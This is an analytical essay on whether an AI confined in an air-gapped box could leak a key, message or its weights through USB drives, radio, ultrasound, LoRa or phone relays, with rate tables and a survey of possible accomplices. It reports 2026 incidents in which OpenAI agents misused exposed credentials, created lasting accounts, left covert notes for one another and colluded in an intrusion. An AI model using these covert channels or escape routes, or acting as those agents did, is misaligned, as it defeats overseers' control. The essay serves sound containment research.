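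Later cases follow the same pattern. In August 2023, the security company Kaspersky described malware that used infected USB drives to take data from isolated systems at industrial organisations in Eastern Europe. Kaspersky attributed it to APT31, an espionage group with suspected links to China. The attackers used more than 15 malicious programs and variants, some to keep remote access, some to gather data and others to send it to computers they controlled.

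People have sometimes taken data out knowingly. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had authorised access to classified documents and reportedly copied them onto portable storage devices before giving them to journalists in 2013.

Attackers prefer a drive because it stores data without errors, can bring new commands back in, and holds far more than any emission could carry. Carrying a full one-terabyte drive between two computers in one minute moves data at an average of 133 billion bits per second, not counting the time to copy the files.

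Attackers have also had access to purpose-built radio links. A leaked NSA catalogue includes Cottonmouth, USB hardware with a hidden radio transmitter and receiver that let an outside operator communicate with software on an isolated computer. Someone had to bring the altered hardware into the building and plug it in, so Cottonmouth doesn't show what an ordinary computer can do with its own emissions.

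The best-known report of malware using an emission channel concerns badBIOS. In 2013, the security researcher Dragos Ruiu said he had found malware that communicated between isolated laptops by ultrasound, using their speakers and microphones. The idea was physically plausible, and in the same year other researchers showed that laptops could exchange 20 bits per second by ultrasound over 19.7 metres. But nobody independently confirmed that badBIOS existed. Even on Ruiu's account, the receiving laptop was already infected.

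The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that attackers don't use emission channels. The record covers only malware that somebody found, and few organisations monitor the radio waves or ultrasound around their computers. Attackers would have most reason to try these channels at sites that strictly forbid USB drives, and such sites tend not to publish their incidents. But the malware would still leave traces on the computer and the infected phone, where investigators do look. Well-funded attackers with strong reasons to get data out have repeatedly used USB malware, but there is no confirmed case of them using sound, heat or a computer's stray radio emissions.

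If a boxed AI's operators carry drives between the box and a connected computer, the AI can use those drives to send out very large amounts of data. The operators can close this route by no longer carrying drives between the two.

### How long a message takes

The shortest possible transmission time is the number of bits divided by the rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1,000 bits per second takes at least 8 billion seconds, or about 254 years. A terabyte is roughly the size of a language model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, set during training) at two bytes each.

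A much smaller model, with eight billion parameters at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes. The table compares both models with a 256-bit encryption key, a 100-character message and a 40,000-bit document, the size Guri uses for a short text file in the RAMBO paper. The rates are the top speeds of BitWhisper, SPECTER, RAMBO within its useful range, a radio channel called TEMPEST-LoRa, and BitJabber.

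| Payload | 8 bits per hour | 1 bit/s | 1,000 bit/s | 21,600 bit/s | 300,000 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 32 hours | 4 min 16 s | 0.26 s | 0.01 s | 0.001 s |
| 100 characters | 100 hours | 13 min 20 s | 0.8 s | 0.04 s | 0.003 s |
| 40,000-bit document | 208 days | 11 hours | 40 s | 1.9 s | 0.13 s |
| 4-gigabyte model | 456,000 years | 1,014 years | 1 year | 17 days | 30 hours |
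| 1-terabyte model | 114 million years | 254,000 years | 254 years | 11.7 years | 309 days |

So even slow channels can leak a key, but nearly all of them are too slow to leak a large model. At its top rate, BitJabber could send the small model in about 30 hours, but a prepared radio would have to stay within range the whole time.

Real transmissions would usually take longer, because these times assume the receiver is always in range. Somebody who sat within 3 metres of the computer with a radio for eight hours a day, receiving 1,000 bits per second, would collect 3.6 megabytes a day. At 260 working days a year, they would need more than 1,000 years to collect a terabyte.

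Errors add time, and they affect some payloads much more than others. If 3% of the bits are wrong, as in RAMBO at 3 metres, a 256-bit key will have about eight wrong bits on average, and the chance that every bit is right is about 1 in 2,400. If the sender transmits the key five times and the receiver takes a majority vote on each bit, the chance of a perfect key rises to about 94%, provided the errors are independent. The whole transmission still takes under 1.3 seconds.

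Text can tolerate more errors than an encryption key. At the same error rate, a 100-character message encoded at eight bits per character would have about 20 wrong characters, and a patient reader could probably still work out what it said. A single wrong bit makes a key useless, and nothing about the key shows which bit is wrong.

Better codes can reduce the throughput lost to errors, but no code can exceed the channel's Shannon capacity. Sending a terabyte in a year would take a continuous rate of about 253,000 bits per second, and most of these experiments were at least hundreds of times slower.

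### What the addressee needs to have

The recipient of model weights needs a computer that can run them. To run at a useful speed, a terabyte of weights generally has to fit into the memory of a group of specialised processors, which would take at least 13 processors if each had 80 gigabytes. The recipient also needs software that matches the model's design and a reason to spend money on running a file of uncertain origin.

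An unfinished copy would be of little use, and after a year at 1,000 bits per second the addressee would have about 0.4% of the terabyte. They would need to believe from the start that the complete copy was worth waiting for. Nobody who found this transmission by chance would leave a receiver running for the 254 years needed to finish it, and even the 309 days at BitJabber's rate would require a planned operation with reliable equipment.

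A key is useful only to someone with access to what it unlocks, such as an intruder who has already copied some encrypted files or can reach a login page. An AI with no accomplice would also have to say what the key unlocks and where to find it. That would add perhaps only a few hundred bits, but the recipient would still need access and a reason to use the key. If the operators find out that a password has leaked, they can change it in minutes.

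An instruction needs somebody willing to follow it. "Plug this machine into the office network." is 42 characters long and would take a third of a second to send at 1,000 bits per second. But only somebody with access to the machine can do it, and that person is probably one of the operators or works with them. They could read the same request on the AI's screen, where it would arrive faster and without errors. A stranger in the next building might be easier to persuade but wouldn't have access to the machine.

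Software also won't act on a sentence it receives unless somebody has designed it to accept commands. A phone running the AirHopper receiver would just forward the sentence to the attacker.

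## Can equipment that nobody has tampered with act as the receiver?

An unmodified commercial radio receiver can sometimes decode a computer's stray emissions. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the video cable of an isolated computer send messages to off-the-shelf receivers for LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard used by devices such as environmental sensors and pet trackers. Their experiment is the strongest counterexample to the claim that somebody must infect a nearby device or bring in a special one.

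### Reading a video cable with a LoRa receiver

As in other air-gap research, the attack starts with malware on the isolated computer. The malware makes the cable between the computer and its monitor emit LoRa packets, which are short bursts of data in the standard's format. Every cable the researchers tried could do this despite its metal shielding. The attack also worked with five monitors, two projectors and a television, and the screen could stay black during transmission.

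The researchers used two kinds of LoRa receiver. A node is the small radio in a sensor or tracker, and a gateway is a fixed station that collects packets from many nodes. Both had standard antennas, and the researchers matched the packets to the receivers' settings. Outdoors, a gateway received packets from an HDMI cable at up to 87.5 metres. With a VGA cable and the same settings, the limit was 39.5 metres. The nodes, tested on a lower frequency, received packets at up to about 52 metres. Indoors, many of the tests stopped at 40 metres because the room was no longer than that. Behind two concrete walls, 10 metres from the computer, the signal was at least as strong as the weakest signals the receivers had decoded in the distance tests.

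In the 87.5-metre test, the computer repeatedly sent a packet of 24 bits, enough for three characters. The researchers defined the maximum distance as the farthest point where any packet arrived intact. At 20 metres with the same settings, 93% of 24-bit packets arrived intact, but the proportion fell sharply for packets longer than 40 bits. A 24-bit packet takes about 0.13 seconds to send at those settings, so even if every packet arrived, the rate would be about 180 bits per second, compared with the paper's theoretical rate of 1,160 bits per second.

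The top rate of 21,600 bits per second came from different settings, at 10 metres. With an HDMI cable, the gateway still received about 21,000 bits per second at 40 metres. In a test at 20 metres with these settings, every packet of up to 360 bits arrived intact, but no 400-bit packet did.

A software-defined radio with a better antenna extended the range to 112 metres for HDMI and 132 metres for VGA, at about 180 bits per second. The signal was no longer standard LoRa, so an attacker would have to supply the receiver. *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster channel that also uses video cables and also requires the attacker to supply the receiver. It reports a peak rate of 8.1 million bits per second and a maximum range of 208 metres. At the peak rate, a terabyte would take 11.4 days, compared with 309 days for BitJabber. Data rates are therefore becoming less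 of an obstacle to leaking a large model, but only for somebody who has set up a radio nearby.

### Why a standard format matters

The AIR-FI signal is only interference to an ordinary Wi-Fi device, but Sun and colleagues imitated a format that their receivers already decode.

LoRa represents data with chirps, tones that sweep steadily across a range of frequencies. The receiver has this waveform built in, so it can add up the signal over a whole chirp, much as a matched filter does, and recover packets that are weaker than the noise. In *NoLoRa*, Majumder, Birk and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a small chip that had no active radio, only a 17-centimetre wire as an antenna. A commercial LoRa receiver decoded its packets from 110 metres away, with a signal about 80 times weaker than the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of −19 decibels).

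The standard also handles synchronisation and error correction. Each packet begins with repeated chirps, which the receiver uses to find the start of the data. Manufacturers built these features for sensors, and descriptions of them are widely available, so an AI trained on technical writing would probably know the format. It could then use a code that equipment outside the air gap already uses, without prior arrangement with anyone.

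The AI would still have to transmit on the right frequency with the right settings. Sun and colleagues tested 21 combinations of the two main settings and matched the receiver to the sender each time. An AI acting alone would have to try one combination after another without feedback.

A suitable receiver also has to be close enough. Devopedia, a reference site for software developers, gives 2 to 3 kilometres as the typical range between an ordinary LoRa device and an outdoor gateway in a city. Network operators can therefore place gateways much farther apart than a video cable can transmit. If each gateway served a circle with a radius of 2.5 kilometres, a computer at a random location in that circle would have about a 1 in 800 chance of being within 87.5 metres of the gateway. The chance is much higher in a building that has its own LoRa sensors and gateway, although the gateway may then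 belong to the organisation that runs the box.

Nodes are more common than gateways but less useful as receivers. To save energy, a battery-powered node usually turns its receiver on only briefly after it transmits, so it would miss most of what a cable sent.

### What happens to a packet after the gateway

LoRa defines the radio signal, and a separate protocol called LoRaWAN defines how a network handles the packets. According to a guide by the device maker Blues, a gateway forwards each packet over the Internet to a network server. The server checks the packet, removes duplicates and passes the data to an application, such as one that displays soil moisture readings.

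The gateway itself does little checking. MultiTech's *Packet Filtering*, a gateway manufacturer's documentation page, explains that a gateway has no list of devices to check packets against. Each data packet includes a device address that begins with a code for the device's network, and an operator can use that code to filter out other networks' traffic. Without such a filter, the gateway also forwards packets from strangers' devices.

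A packet from an unregistered device normally gets no further than the network server. The server looks for a registered device with the packet's address and uses that device's secret key to check the packet's integrity code. If the check fails, the server discards the packet. In the forum thread *Migrating from a different server product to Chirpstack*, an administrator described such a case after connecting gateways to a new network server. Correctly formatted packets from the organisation's existing sensors appeared in the gateway's live view, but the new server ignored them because it had no record of the sensors' connections, so the data did not reach the application.

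A device can gain access to a network in two ways, both described in xislora's *Join Server*. It can send a request to join, after which the server generates an address and keys for it, or somebody can give it an address and keys in advance. Both require some preparation on the network's side. Joining also requires the device to receive a reply, and a video cable can't receive one. For the same reason, a cable couldn't use the connection test in *TR007 Developing LoRaWAN Devices*, in which a device requests acknowledgement of a message from the network.

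Charles Lohr's *LoLRa* project shows that a public network will carry packets from hardware with no radio if somebody has registered the hardware. It uses cheap microcontrollers, small computers on a single chip, to send packets through The Things Network, a public LoRaWAN network with gateways all over the world. Before a device can send anything, its user has to open an account, register the device and copy its address and keys onto it. The account holder can then collect the messages. They are encrypted, so the gateway owners can't read them, but The Things Network holds the keys and can.

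In one of Lohr's February 2024 tests, in the centre of an American city, a commercial gateway received packets from up to 132 metres away. The longest test reached 2,580 metres using a drone and a purpose-made antenna. Lohr describes these as peak ranges and warns that reliable operation is limited to much shorter distances.

Sun and colleagues tested reception but not relaying. They assume that the attacker already has an encryption key and a server on the Internet, and that other people's gateways could forward the packets to that server. In the experiments, the packets went only to their own nodes and gateways.

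The longest-range packets were also too short to work on a LoRaWAN network. A LoRaWAN data packet needs 13 bytes, or 104 bits, for its address, counter, integrity code and other overhead, before any message. At the settings that reached 87.5 metres, reception fell sharply beyond 40 bits, so a valid LoRaWAN packet would probably not have arrived intact. The fastest settings allowed packets that were long enough, but LoRaWAN networks have traditionally not used those settings. A valid packet might get through at intermediate settings and a shorter distance, but that would need testing.

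### A relay without an addressee

A gateway provides several of the things a lone AI lacks: a receiver that runs all day, a decoder for a published format, and an Internet connection. These may be enough to complete the leak for a human attacker who has registered a device and is waiting to collect the data. An AI with no accomplice has nobody to do either.

More gateways would not help an unregistered device. Devopedia describes an experiment in which 148 gateways connected to The Things Network received a packet from a weather balloon, the farthest of them about 702 kilometres away. If an unregistered device had sent that packet, the network should have discarded all 148 copies.

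A gateway's operator might still see an unregistered packet in a live view or a log. An AI that wanted strangers to read its message could leave the text unencrypted. But the message would be one of many entries from unfamiliar devices, and the software might show it as a string of numbers and letters that someone would have to convert into text.

Gateway owners do sometimes investigate such traffic. In *A lot of unknown joint request in some gateways*, a user posting as mario (2025) complained that join requests from nonexistent devices were using up the gateways' Internet data. Someone replied that this was a common complaint and that some people had tracked down the transmitters and told their owners the devices were badly configured. So an unprepared stranger might well trace a stray LoRa signal to its source, though these people wanted the transmissions to stop.

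### Phones as relays

Apple's Find My network, which normally helps people find lost property, has also carried data for devices with no Internet connection of their own. An AirTag, a small tracking tag, broadcasts a key over Bluetooth, and any nearby Apple device uploads an encrypted report of its own location, linked to that key. The tag's owner can then request and decrypt the reports.

Positive Security's *Send My* (2021) used a cheap microcontroller with Bluetooth to broadcast keys that encoded a message. Strangers' Apple devices uploaded reports for those keys, and a program on a Mac recovered the message by checking which keys had reports. The program needed an Apple account, but any account would do. The microcontroller sent about 3 bytes per second, so it could broadcast a message containing a 256-bit key in about 11 seconds, but data usually took between 1 and 60 minutes to arrive.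 *TagAlong* (Bellon, Yen and Pannuto, 2022) modified Positive Security's sending and collecting software to carry data from other embedded devices over the same network.

The phones' owners had not installed anything and did not need to know they were carrying data. The phones also store what they receive until they next have a connection, so Positive Security suggested that visitors' phones might carry data out of air-gapped sites or even shielded rooms.

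An air-gapped computer normally has no working Bluetooth transmitter, so it can't use this method directly. Sun and colleagues' published experiments cover only LoRa and similar signals, but they think their approach could extend to other wireless standards, and they report measurable emissions from HDMI cables in the band that Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use. If somebody could imitate Bluetooth closely enough, a large share of the phones in any office could become relays, and a nearby gateway would matter much less.

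Finding an addressee would still be difficult. Apple's server returned reports only for keys that somebody requested, so nobody could come across a message by browsing. A person using Positive Security's program had to enter the sender's ID, one of about 4.3 billion possible values.

### Ordinary radios and recording equipment

A person with an AM radio can sometimes receive a signal from a computer without an agreed code. *PowerHammer* (2018) describes Tempest for Eliza, an open-source program that made a computer monitor transmit audio as AM radio signals. Sun and colleagues report that the program played music and had a range of less than 5 metres. The radio turns the signal into sound, so anyone within range who tunes to the right frequency can hear the music.

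If a computer could transmit intelligible speech in the same way, a listener could understand it without a code, a program or an account. Tempest for Eliza did not demonstrate speech, but speech is probably the simplest way for a lone AI to reach an unprepared person. The radio would have to be within a few metres and tuned to the right frequency. Someone who heard a faint voice behind their usual programme would probably assume it was another station.

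Other equipment records its surroundings for later use. *USBee* (2016) describes an earlier channel, VisiSploit, in which a remote camera picked up data from an invisible image on a computer screen. An ordinary security camera might also record a blinking light. At 25 frames per second, it could capture up to about 12 on-off cycles per second. But security systems often overwrite their footage after a few weeks, so somebody would have to become suspicious before then to recover the data.

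Recording equipment also discards some information before storing the rest. Many voice systems take 16,000 samples per second, which preserves only sounds below 8 kHz. The file would not contain an ultrasonic signal, even if the microphone had picked it up.

Electricity meters lose more information. *PowerHammer* introduced a channel that varies the current in a power line, and Zhang and colleagues list its rate as 1,000 bits per second. A smart meter that stores one total every half hour can't record changes that fast. If a computer sent one bit per half hour by using more or less power, it could send 48 bits a day, and a 256-bit key would take more than five days. Ordinary changes in lighting or heating could also easily hide the signal. A desktop that draws an extra 100 watts for half an hour uses an extra 0.05 kilowatt-hours, which is only 0.2% of the 25 kilowatt-hours that an office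 building with an average load of 50 kilowatts uses in that time.

Radio-monitoring stations have sensitive receivers, but they would have to store a great deal of data to preserve an unknown signal. Recording a single 125 kHz channel at two bytes per sample produces about 21.6 gigabytes a day. Recording everything from 10 to 1,000 MHz, the range in which Sun and colleagues could control the cable's emissions, would produce about 170 terabytes a day. A station that stores only the signal strength at each frequency could show that something had transmitted, but could not recover the message. Any station would also need to be within a few hundred metres of the computer, judging by the ranges in these experiments.

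A recording may therefore contain a trace of a message that nobody decodes unless an investigator already suspects the computer and looks for a message.

### How much unmodified equipment can do

Many devices without a radio can still detect radio signals. In *Talking to the Airgap* (2025), Staat, Davidovich and Paar tested twelve commercial embedded devices, which are small computers built into other products, and two prototypes of their own. None had a radio, but all fourteen responded to signals between 300 and 1,000 MHz because parts of their circuits picked them up accidentally. An attacker had to run malicious code on a device to make it a working receiver. Many such devices in an office could respond to a boxed AI's signal without any of them decoding it.

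The table compares the cases by how far the signal got and what people had to arrange beforehand.

| Equipment | Detected the signal | Decoded it | Relayed it | What people arranged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded devices without radios, tested by Staat and colleagues | Yes | Only with malicious code | No | Malicious code on the device |
| AM radio with Tempest for Eliza | Yes | Yes, as sound | No | A radio tuned to the right frequency |
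| LoRa nodes and gateways, tested by Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Receivers with matching settings |
| Public LoRaWAN network, used by *LoLRa* | Yes | Yes | Yes | An account, a registered device and its keys |
| Apple devices, used by Positive Security | Yes, over Bluetooth | Not needed for relaying | Yes | A Bluetooth sender, a collecting program and the code |

Unmodified equipment has performed every step up to and including relaying, but no experiment has combined all of them with an ordinary air-gapped computer as the sender. Sun and colleagues used such a computer but did not test a public relay. *LoLRa* and *Send My* used public relays, but their senders were microcontrollers that people had programmed and equipped for the purpose. Sending from an ordinary computer through a public relay looks technically plausible at short range, at least for an attacker who has registered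 a device.

None of the equipment acted on the content of a message. Some LoRaWAN applications do act automatically, for example by opening a valve when a sensor reports dry soil, but they normally accept data only from registered devices. A boxed AI could get around this if its computer stored the address and keys of a registered sensor. The application might then accept a false reading from the AI and open the valve without anyone reading the message. The AI could still trigger only the actions that somebody had already programmed as responses to that sensor.

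## Could a boxed AI recruit or create a listener from inside?

Most of the receivers in air-gap experiments were phones, watches or computers that somebody had already infected. A boxed AI might try to infect one itself, but this plan is circular. To turn a phone outside the box into a receiver, the AI would have to send it a program, thousands of bits long, in a form that the phone will accept and run. But a phone can't accept and run code sent through a computer's stray emissions until it already has that program.

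A stronger signal or a better code doesn't help, because neither changes the phone. The first receiver has to come from outside the emission channel. An earlier copy of the AI might have prepared one before the operators sealed the box, or a person might carry one across the air gap. A spy or another AI might already be listening for reasons of its own. A device might also have a fault that lets the signal itself change what the device does.

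Any route that could deliver the receiver program could usually deliver the AI's message too. In that case, an emission channel adds something only if the route closes after one use. Staat and colleagues describe this situation for human attackers trying to send new commands to malware behind an air gap. Bringing in another infected drive requires physical access again, tampering with a supplier's products usually works only once, and defenders who have discovered an attack can block either route.

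### Code and accounts left outside

An AI that once had network access could have left a program or an account outside for later use. This assumes that it (or another copy of it) prepared for confinement, that nobody removed what it left, and that the boxed copy knows how to use it.

AI agents with network access have left things behind, according to OpenAI's August 2026 report on its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In May, agents in an unrelated research project used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. One of them also set up a small application there that relayed web traffic. In June, an agent created a lasting user account on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the agents' software packages. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports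 that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's also posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks.

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to the agents' attempts to solve their evaluation tasks. The episode therefore shows that an AI could leave something outside, but not that it would do so to prepare for its own confinement. The Artifactory account also lasted only about nine days after the agent created it, until OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July.

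None of these leftovers could have picked up a radio signal. A web application runs in a data centre, which may be hundreds of kilometres from the box and has no antenna to receive its signal. An account on a public relay network would be more useful if a gateway were within range and something outside acted on the messages.

The boxed copy would also need the account's secret keys. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so a copy loaded from the original file wouldn't contain the keys to an account that another copy opened last week. Somebody would have to bring the keys into the box, perhaps without noticing, in the AI's files or in data for a later round of training.

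Training may carry over a habit. On 8 July, three days after OpenAI shut down the compromised server, agents found a new way to leave notes for each other on Artifactory. OpenAI says it had trained these agents while earlier agents were exchanging notes there. That doesn't prove that the training caused the behaviour, but it makes a fresh copy's ignorance of where to leave notes a weaker safeguard than it seems. A model is more likely to learn that such places exist than to memorise a key.

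### Devices that people carry in and out

An infected USB drive can create a listener without an existing channel, because a person carries the data out. The AI needs to be able to write to the drive, and a computer outside has to run what it wrote. This way of gaining a listener has the best evidence, since the known malware for crossing air gaps relied on USB media.

The drive can also carry the AI's messages, so the emission channel is nearly redundant. Emissions would matter only for information that arose after the drive left, such as a password the operators changed the following week.

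The AI would also have to write a receiver program that worked the first time. Human attackers can buy the same model of phone and test their software on it, but an AI with no phone in its box could not check whether its program ran or whether the microphone picked up the signal. If the program failed, the AI would not find out, and it might not be able to try again.

Operators can create the same problem without an infected drive. If they ask a boxed AI to write software and then run it on a connected computer, they have installed the AI's code themselves. That code could include a receiver, although a receiver would add little once the code was running on a computer with Internet access.

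### A bystander who notices

A person wouldn't need to be infected, but they would have to notice the signal, suspect that it was a message, work out the code and want to help. The evidence suggests that the first two steps are unlikely, even in cases where the messages were far easier to read than a radio signal.

OpenAI's staff took weeks to grasp what their agents were doing on Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent left a file there asking any other agent that had a certain document to upload it. Others began leaving similar notes, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent taking part. On 27 June, a security tool flagged related activity, and the staff who responded traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using the service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Even in early July, after the server had failed, the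 leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise how significant the messages were.

Those messages were on a server the company owned, and the early ones were in plain text. An office worker who heard a faint hum from a computer would have much less to go on. The episode is also a warning to operators, because people who overlook a plea for help can also overlook an escape attempt.

Even if somebody decoded the signal, the AI would have to persuade them slowly and without hearing their objections. Somebody who already believed that the AI deserved to be free might set up a receiver on purpose, but the AI would not have recruited that accomplice.

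### A spy who is already listening

A spy could be more useful to the AI than a bystander, because spies bring good equipment and look for weak signals. But the spy would have to be monitoring the right kind of emission from the AI's building, recognise a deliberate message and have some reason to do what the AI asked.

Governments have long taken this kind of spying seriously. Staat and colleagues cite the TEMPEST standards, which strictly limit the emissions of sensitive equipment and require shielded enclosures. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how often spies monitor a particular building, since both they and their targets keep it secret. A company with valuable AI models is a plausible target, but that doesn't show that anyone is monitoring it.

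Even an expert listener may not know the code an AI is using. Staat and colleagues mention two channels, SpiralSpy and DiskSpy, in which someone outside aims a radar at a computer and reads data from the vibrations of its fans or hard disk. The outsider supplies both the radar beam and the receiver, so the computer needs to produce only small movements. But software inside the computer has to vary those movements in a pattern the outsider can decode, and an AI acting alone wouldn't know which pattern to use.

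A listener needs no shared code to read text on a screen. In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a television set with a few additions could reproduce a computer monitor's picture from its radio emissions. A spy doing this today could read whatever the AI displayed. The operators could read it too, unless they were away when the AI displayed it.

The spy would most likely want the AI's weights, its owner's research or the data in the box. An AI that helped could seriously harm its owner and gain nothing, because a government that stole a powerful model would have good reason to run it in a box too. The AI might offer secrets in exchange for its release, but on a one-way channel it couldn't negotiate or find out whether the spy had kept the bargain.

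### A way into the box

A spy or another outsider might be able to answer by radio. In the devices that Staat and colleagues tested, which had no radio, tracks on the circuit board act as accidental antennas. The chip's analogue-to-digital converter turns the resulting voltages into numbers, which malicious code on the device reads as data.

In the main test, the researchers sent a microcontroller development board about 12,500 random bits at 1,000 bits per second. From 3 metres away, the board received them without errors. From 20 metres, 6.2% of the bits were wrong, few enough for standard error correction to repair. The signal also got through from 5 metres away behind a concrete wall.

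The paper's abstract mentions reception from tens of metres and speeds of up to 100,000 bits per second, but these figures come from different tests. At 100,000 bits per second, the researchers showed only that they could make out an alternating pattern of ones and zeros, and their usual test distance was 1 metre. They didn't measure an error rate at that speed.

The long-range results also needed a transmitter of about 20 watts with a directional antenna. At 50 milliwatts and a distance of 1 metre, 7.9% of the bits were wrong. A desktop computer connected to the board decoded the signal. Staat and colleagues expect an attacker could put the whole receiver on the device with moderate extra work, and they think the method might extend to phones and laptops, which they did not test.

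Eight of the devices the researchers examined were cryptocurrency wallets, and some manufacturers advertise theirs as air-gapped. To run their own code on the wallets, they removed the processors and soldered in blank ones. They also tested bare circuit boards, because a case can weaken the signal. In their shielding test, a metal enclosure removed the effect. Ordinary emission tests measure only what leaves a device, so passing one does not guarantee that signals can't get in.

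The table lists this result alongside the earlier methods that Staat and colleagues compare it to. The distances and rates are maximums and may come from different tests.

| Signal sent into the box | What picks it up | Distance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Temperature sensor | 0.4 m | 0.002 bit/s |
| Laser light | Indicator light (LED) | 25 m | 18,200 bit/s |
| Ultrasound | Microphone | 8 m | 166 bit/s |
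| Infrared light | Camera | 130 m | 100 bit/s |
| Very strong radio signal | Temperature sensor | 20 m | 2.5 bit/s |
| Radio signal (Staat and colleagues) | The device's own circuits | 20 m | 1,000 bit/s |

Human attackers face the obstacle of getting malicious code onto the receiving device. A boxed AI that fully controlled such a device could write the code itself. An outsider could then confirm that a message had arrived, ask for a repeat or send instructions, so the AI would have feedback to act on.

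But an outsider would have to bring a transmitter, know which frequencies the device responds to and decide to contact the AI, and anyone who did all that to help it would already be an accomplice. On its own, the AI could at most find signs of a nearby phone. A mobile phone can transmit at about 200 milliwatts, so a sensitive board might react to one about a metre away, but the reaction wouldn't show that the phone was running a receiver.

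Devices outside the box have the same accidental antennas, but the AI could hardly use them. It would first have to get its code onto those devices, and then send them a strong enough signal. At 20 metres, the development board was receiving about 0.2 milliwatts. US rules limit a home computer's emissions at these frequencies to a field of 200 microvolts per metre, measured 3 metres away. A computer at that limit, radiating equally in all directions, would emit about 12 nanowatts at any one frequency, roughly 17,000 times less than the power the board received.

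Staat and colleagues consider a two-way link between two air-gapped devices physically viable but leave it to future work. These figures suggest it would work only at very short range, unless the sending device radiated far more than the rules allow.

### Devices that mishandle a signal

A signal might also turn an uninfected device into a receiver, but it would have to make the device store and run a working program, with thousands of bits in the right order. Staat and colleagues list many experiments in which radio interference made healthy equipment malfunction, including temperature sensors, cameras, touchscreens and the wiring that carries data between a device's components. These faults could matter in themselves, but a fault such as a false temperature reading doesn't make the device a receiver.

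The 2.5-bit-per-second radio channel used kilowatts of power to send data by changing the readings of a temperature sensor. It relied on software inside the target to interpret the changes, and the radio interference did not install that software.

Some devices can already decode and follow commands from anyone. In April 2017, a Burger King television advertisement included the phrase that activates Google Home speakers, followed by a question about the company's hamburger. Speakers in viewers' homes responded by reading a Wikipedia article aloud. Nobody had tampered with them, and the advertisement needed no secret code because Google had built the speakers to process spoken English.

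A boxed computer with a loudspeaker could get around this circularity by speaking to a voice assistant in the same room, and some assistants can send messages or make calls. The assistant would carry out only the commands that its maker and owner allow, and it might first check the speaker's voice or ask for a password. Anyone nearby would hear the request. Operators can easily prevent this by removing the loudspeaker or the assistant.

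Software faults in radio equipment could give an attacker more control. In 2017, the security company Armis described flaws in Bluetooth software that let an attacker within range take over some phones and computers without their owners doing anything. Such an attack needs a correct Bluetooth signal and usually several exchanges with the target, but a boxed AI would not receive the replies.

Capable AI agents are good at finding software faults, but those at OpenAI could see the results of their attempts. On 8 May, one tried to reach the Internet by exploiting Artifactory and failed. Other agents succeeded by 26 May, partly by using information they had exchanged. A boxed AI attacking a phone in the next office could not tell a failed attempt from a successful one, so it would have much less to learn from.

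### Other copies of the AI

Other copies of the same model might run outside the box, and they would be much better prepared than a stranger to understand its messages. But at least one of them would have to control a suitable sensor within range, look for a signal and be willing to help.

There is good evidence that AI agents look for each other and cooperate without being told to. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face intrusion with the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The first agents to leave notes did not know who would read them. Later, the agents developed rules for sorting messages and addressing them to particular recipients.

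The July 2026 intrusion, however, began through a permitted network service, not a physical emission. Artifactory stored each note until somebody read it, and OpenAI had given the agents credentials to use the service. The agents had other reasons to explore it, so they were likely to come across the notes. A radio signal, by contrast, lasts only as long as the transmission, and a copy of the AI in a distant data centre cannot pick it up.

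OpenAI has since tested whether agents can communicate without such a service. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* covers the red-team tests, which were reported in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) explains that isolated agents on shared hardware could signal to each other when both cooperated, mostly with guidance from the testers. Both agents were on the same physical machine, so neither had to reach a listener across an air gap.

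OpenAI's training environment is not a true air gap either. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication after the intrusion, and its test agents found flaws in almost all of them. Those flawed connections give an AI better options than radio emissions.

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in September that two isolated computers next to each other can communicate because they have temperature sensors. BitWhisper supports this, but only when both computers run cooperating software, and only at a very low data rate. If each computer ran a copy of the same AI, the copies might be able to write that software. But both would still be isolated, so the pair would have no listener outside unless one of the computers had some other way out.

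A copy on an ordinary office laptop would be a more serious concern. AI agents now work on people's own computers, and a laptop has a microphone and a Wi-Fi chip. An agent with permission to use the microphone could record sound and search it for patterns. It would have to do this alongside or instead of its assigned work, without its user or a monitoring system stopping it. No published experiment has tested whether an agent would look for such a signal without being told to.

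Only copies with a sensor near the box add to this risk, so the total number running in the world is a poor measure of it. Suppose 100 laptops in a building each run a copy, and each copy has a 1% chance of looking for a signal. If the copies decide independently, the chance that at least one looks is about 63%. But they share the same weights, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If the 1% reflects doubt about whether training produced a model that looks for such signals, then either nearly all the copies look or none do, and the chance that at least one looks is about 1%. The copies have different tasks and instructions, so the true figure would fall between 1% and 63%.

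A copy that did look might not gain much by helping. If it is the same model and already has Internet access, it can do almost anything the boxed copy could do outside. The boxed copy can add only what is found inside the box, such as confidential data or a password. A newer and more capable model in the box would have more to offer, but the models outside would then be older and have less in common with it. The helper may not need identical weights, since OpenAI found that agents based on two different models took part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

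Operators therefore can't assume that a boxed AI has no accomplice just because no person is helping it. The assumption is reasonable if no AI system with a suitable sensor is within range, which operators can ensure by keeping phones, laptops and similar devices away. If such a system is within range, whether the assumption holds depends on how that system behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes ongoing tests in which the company's strongest models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Such tests can reveal what the models are able to do when asked to try, which is different from what they would do unprompted.

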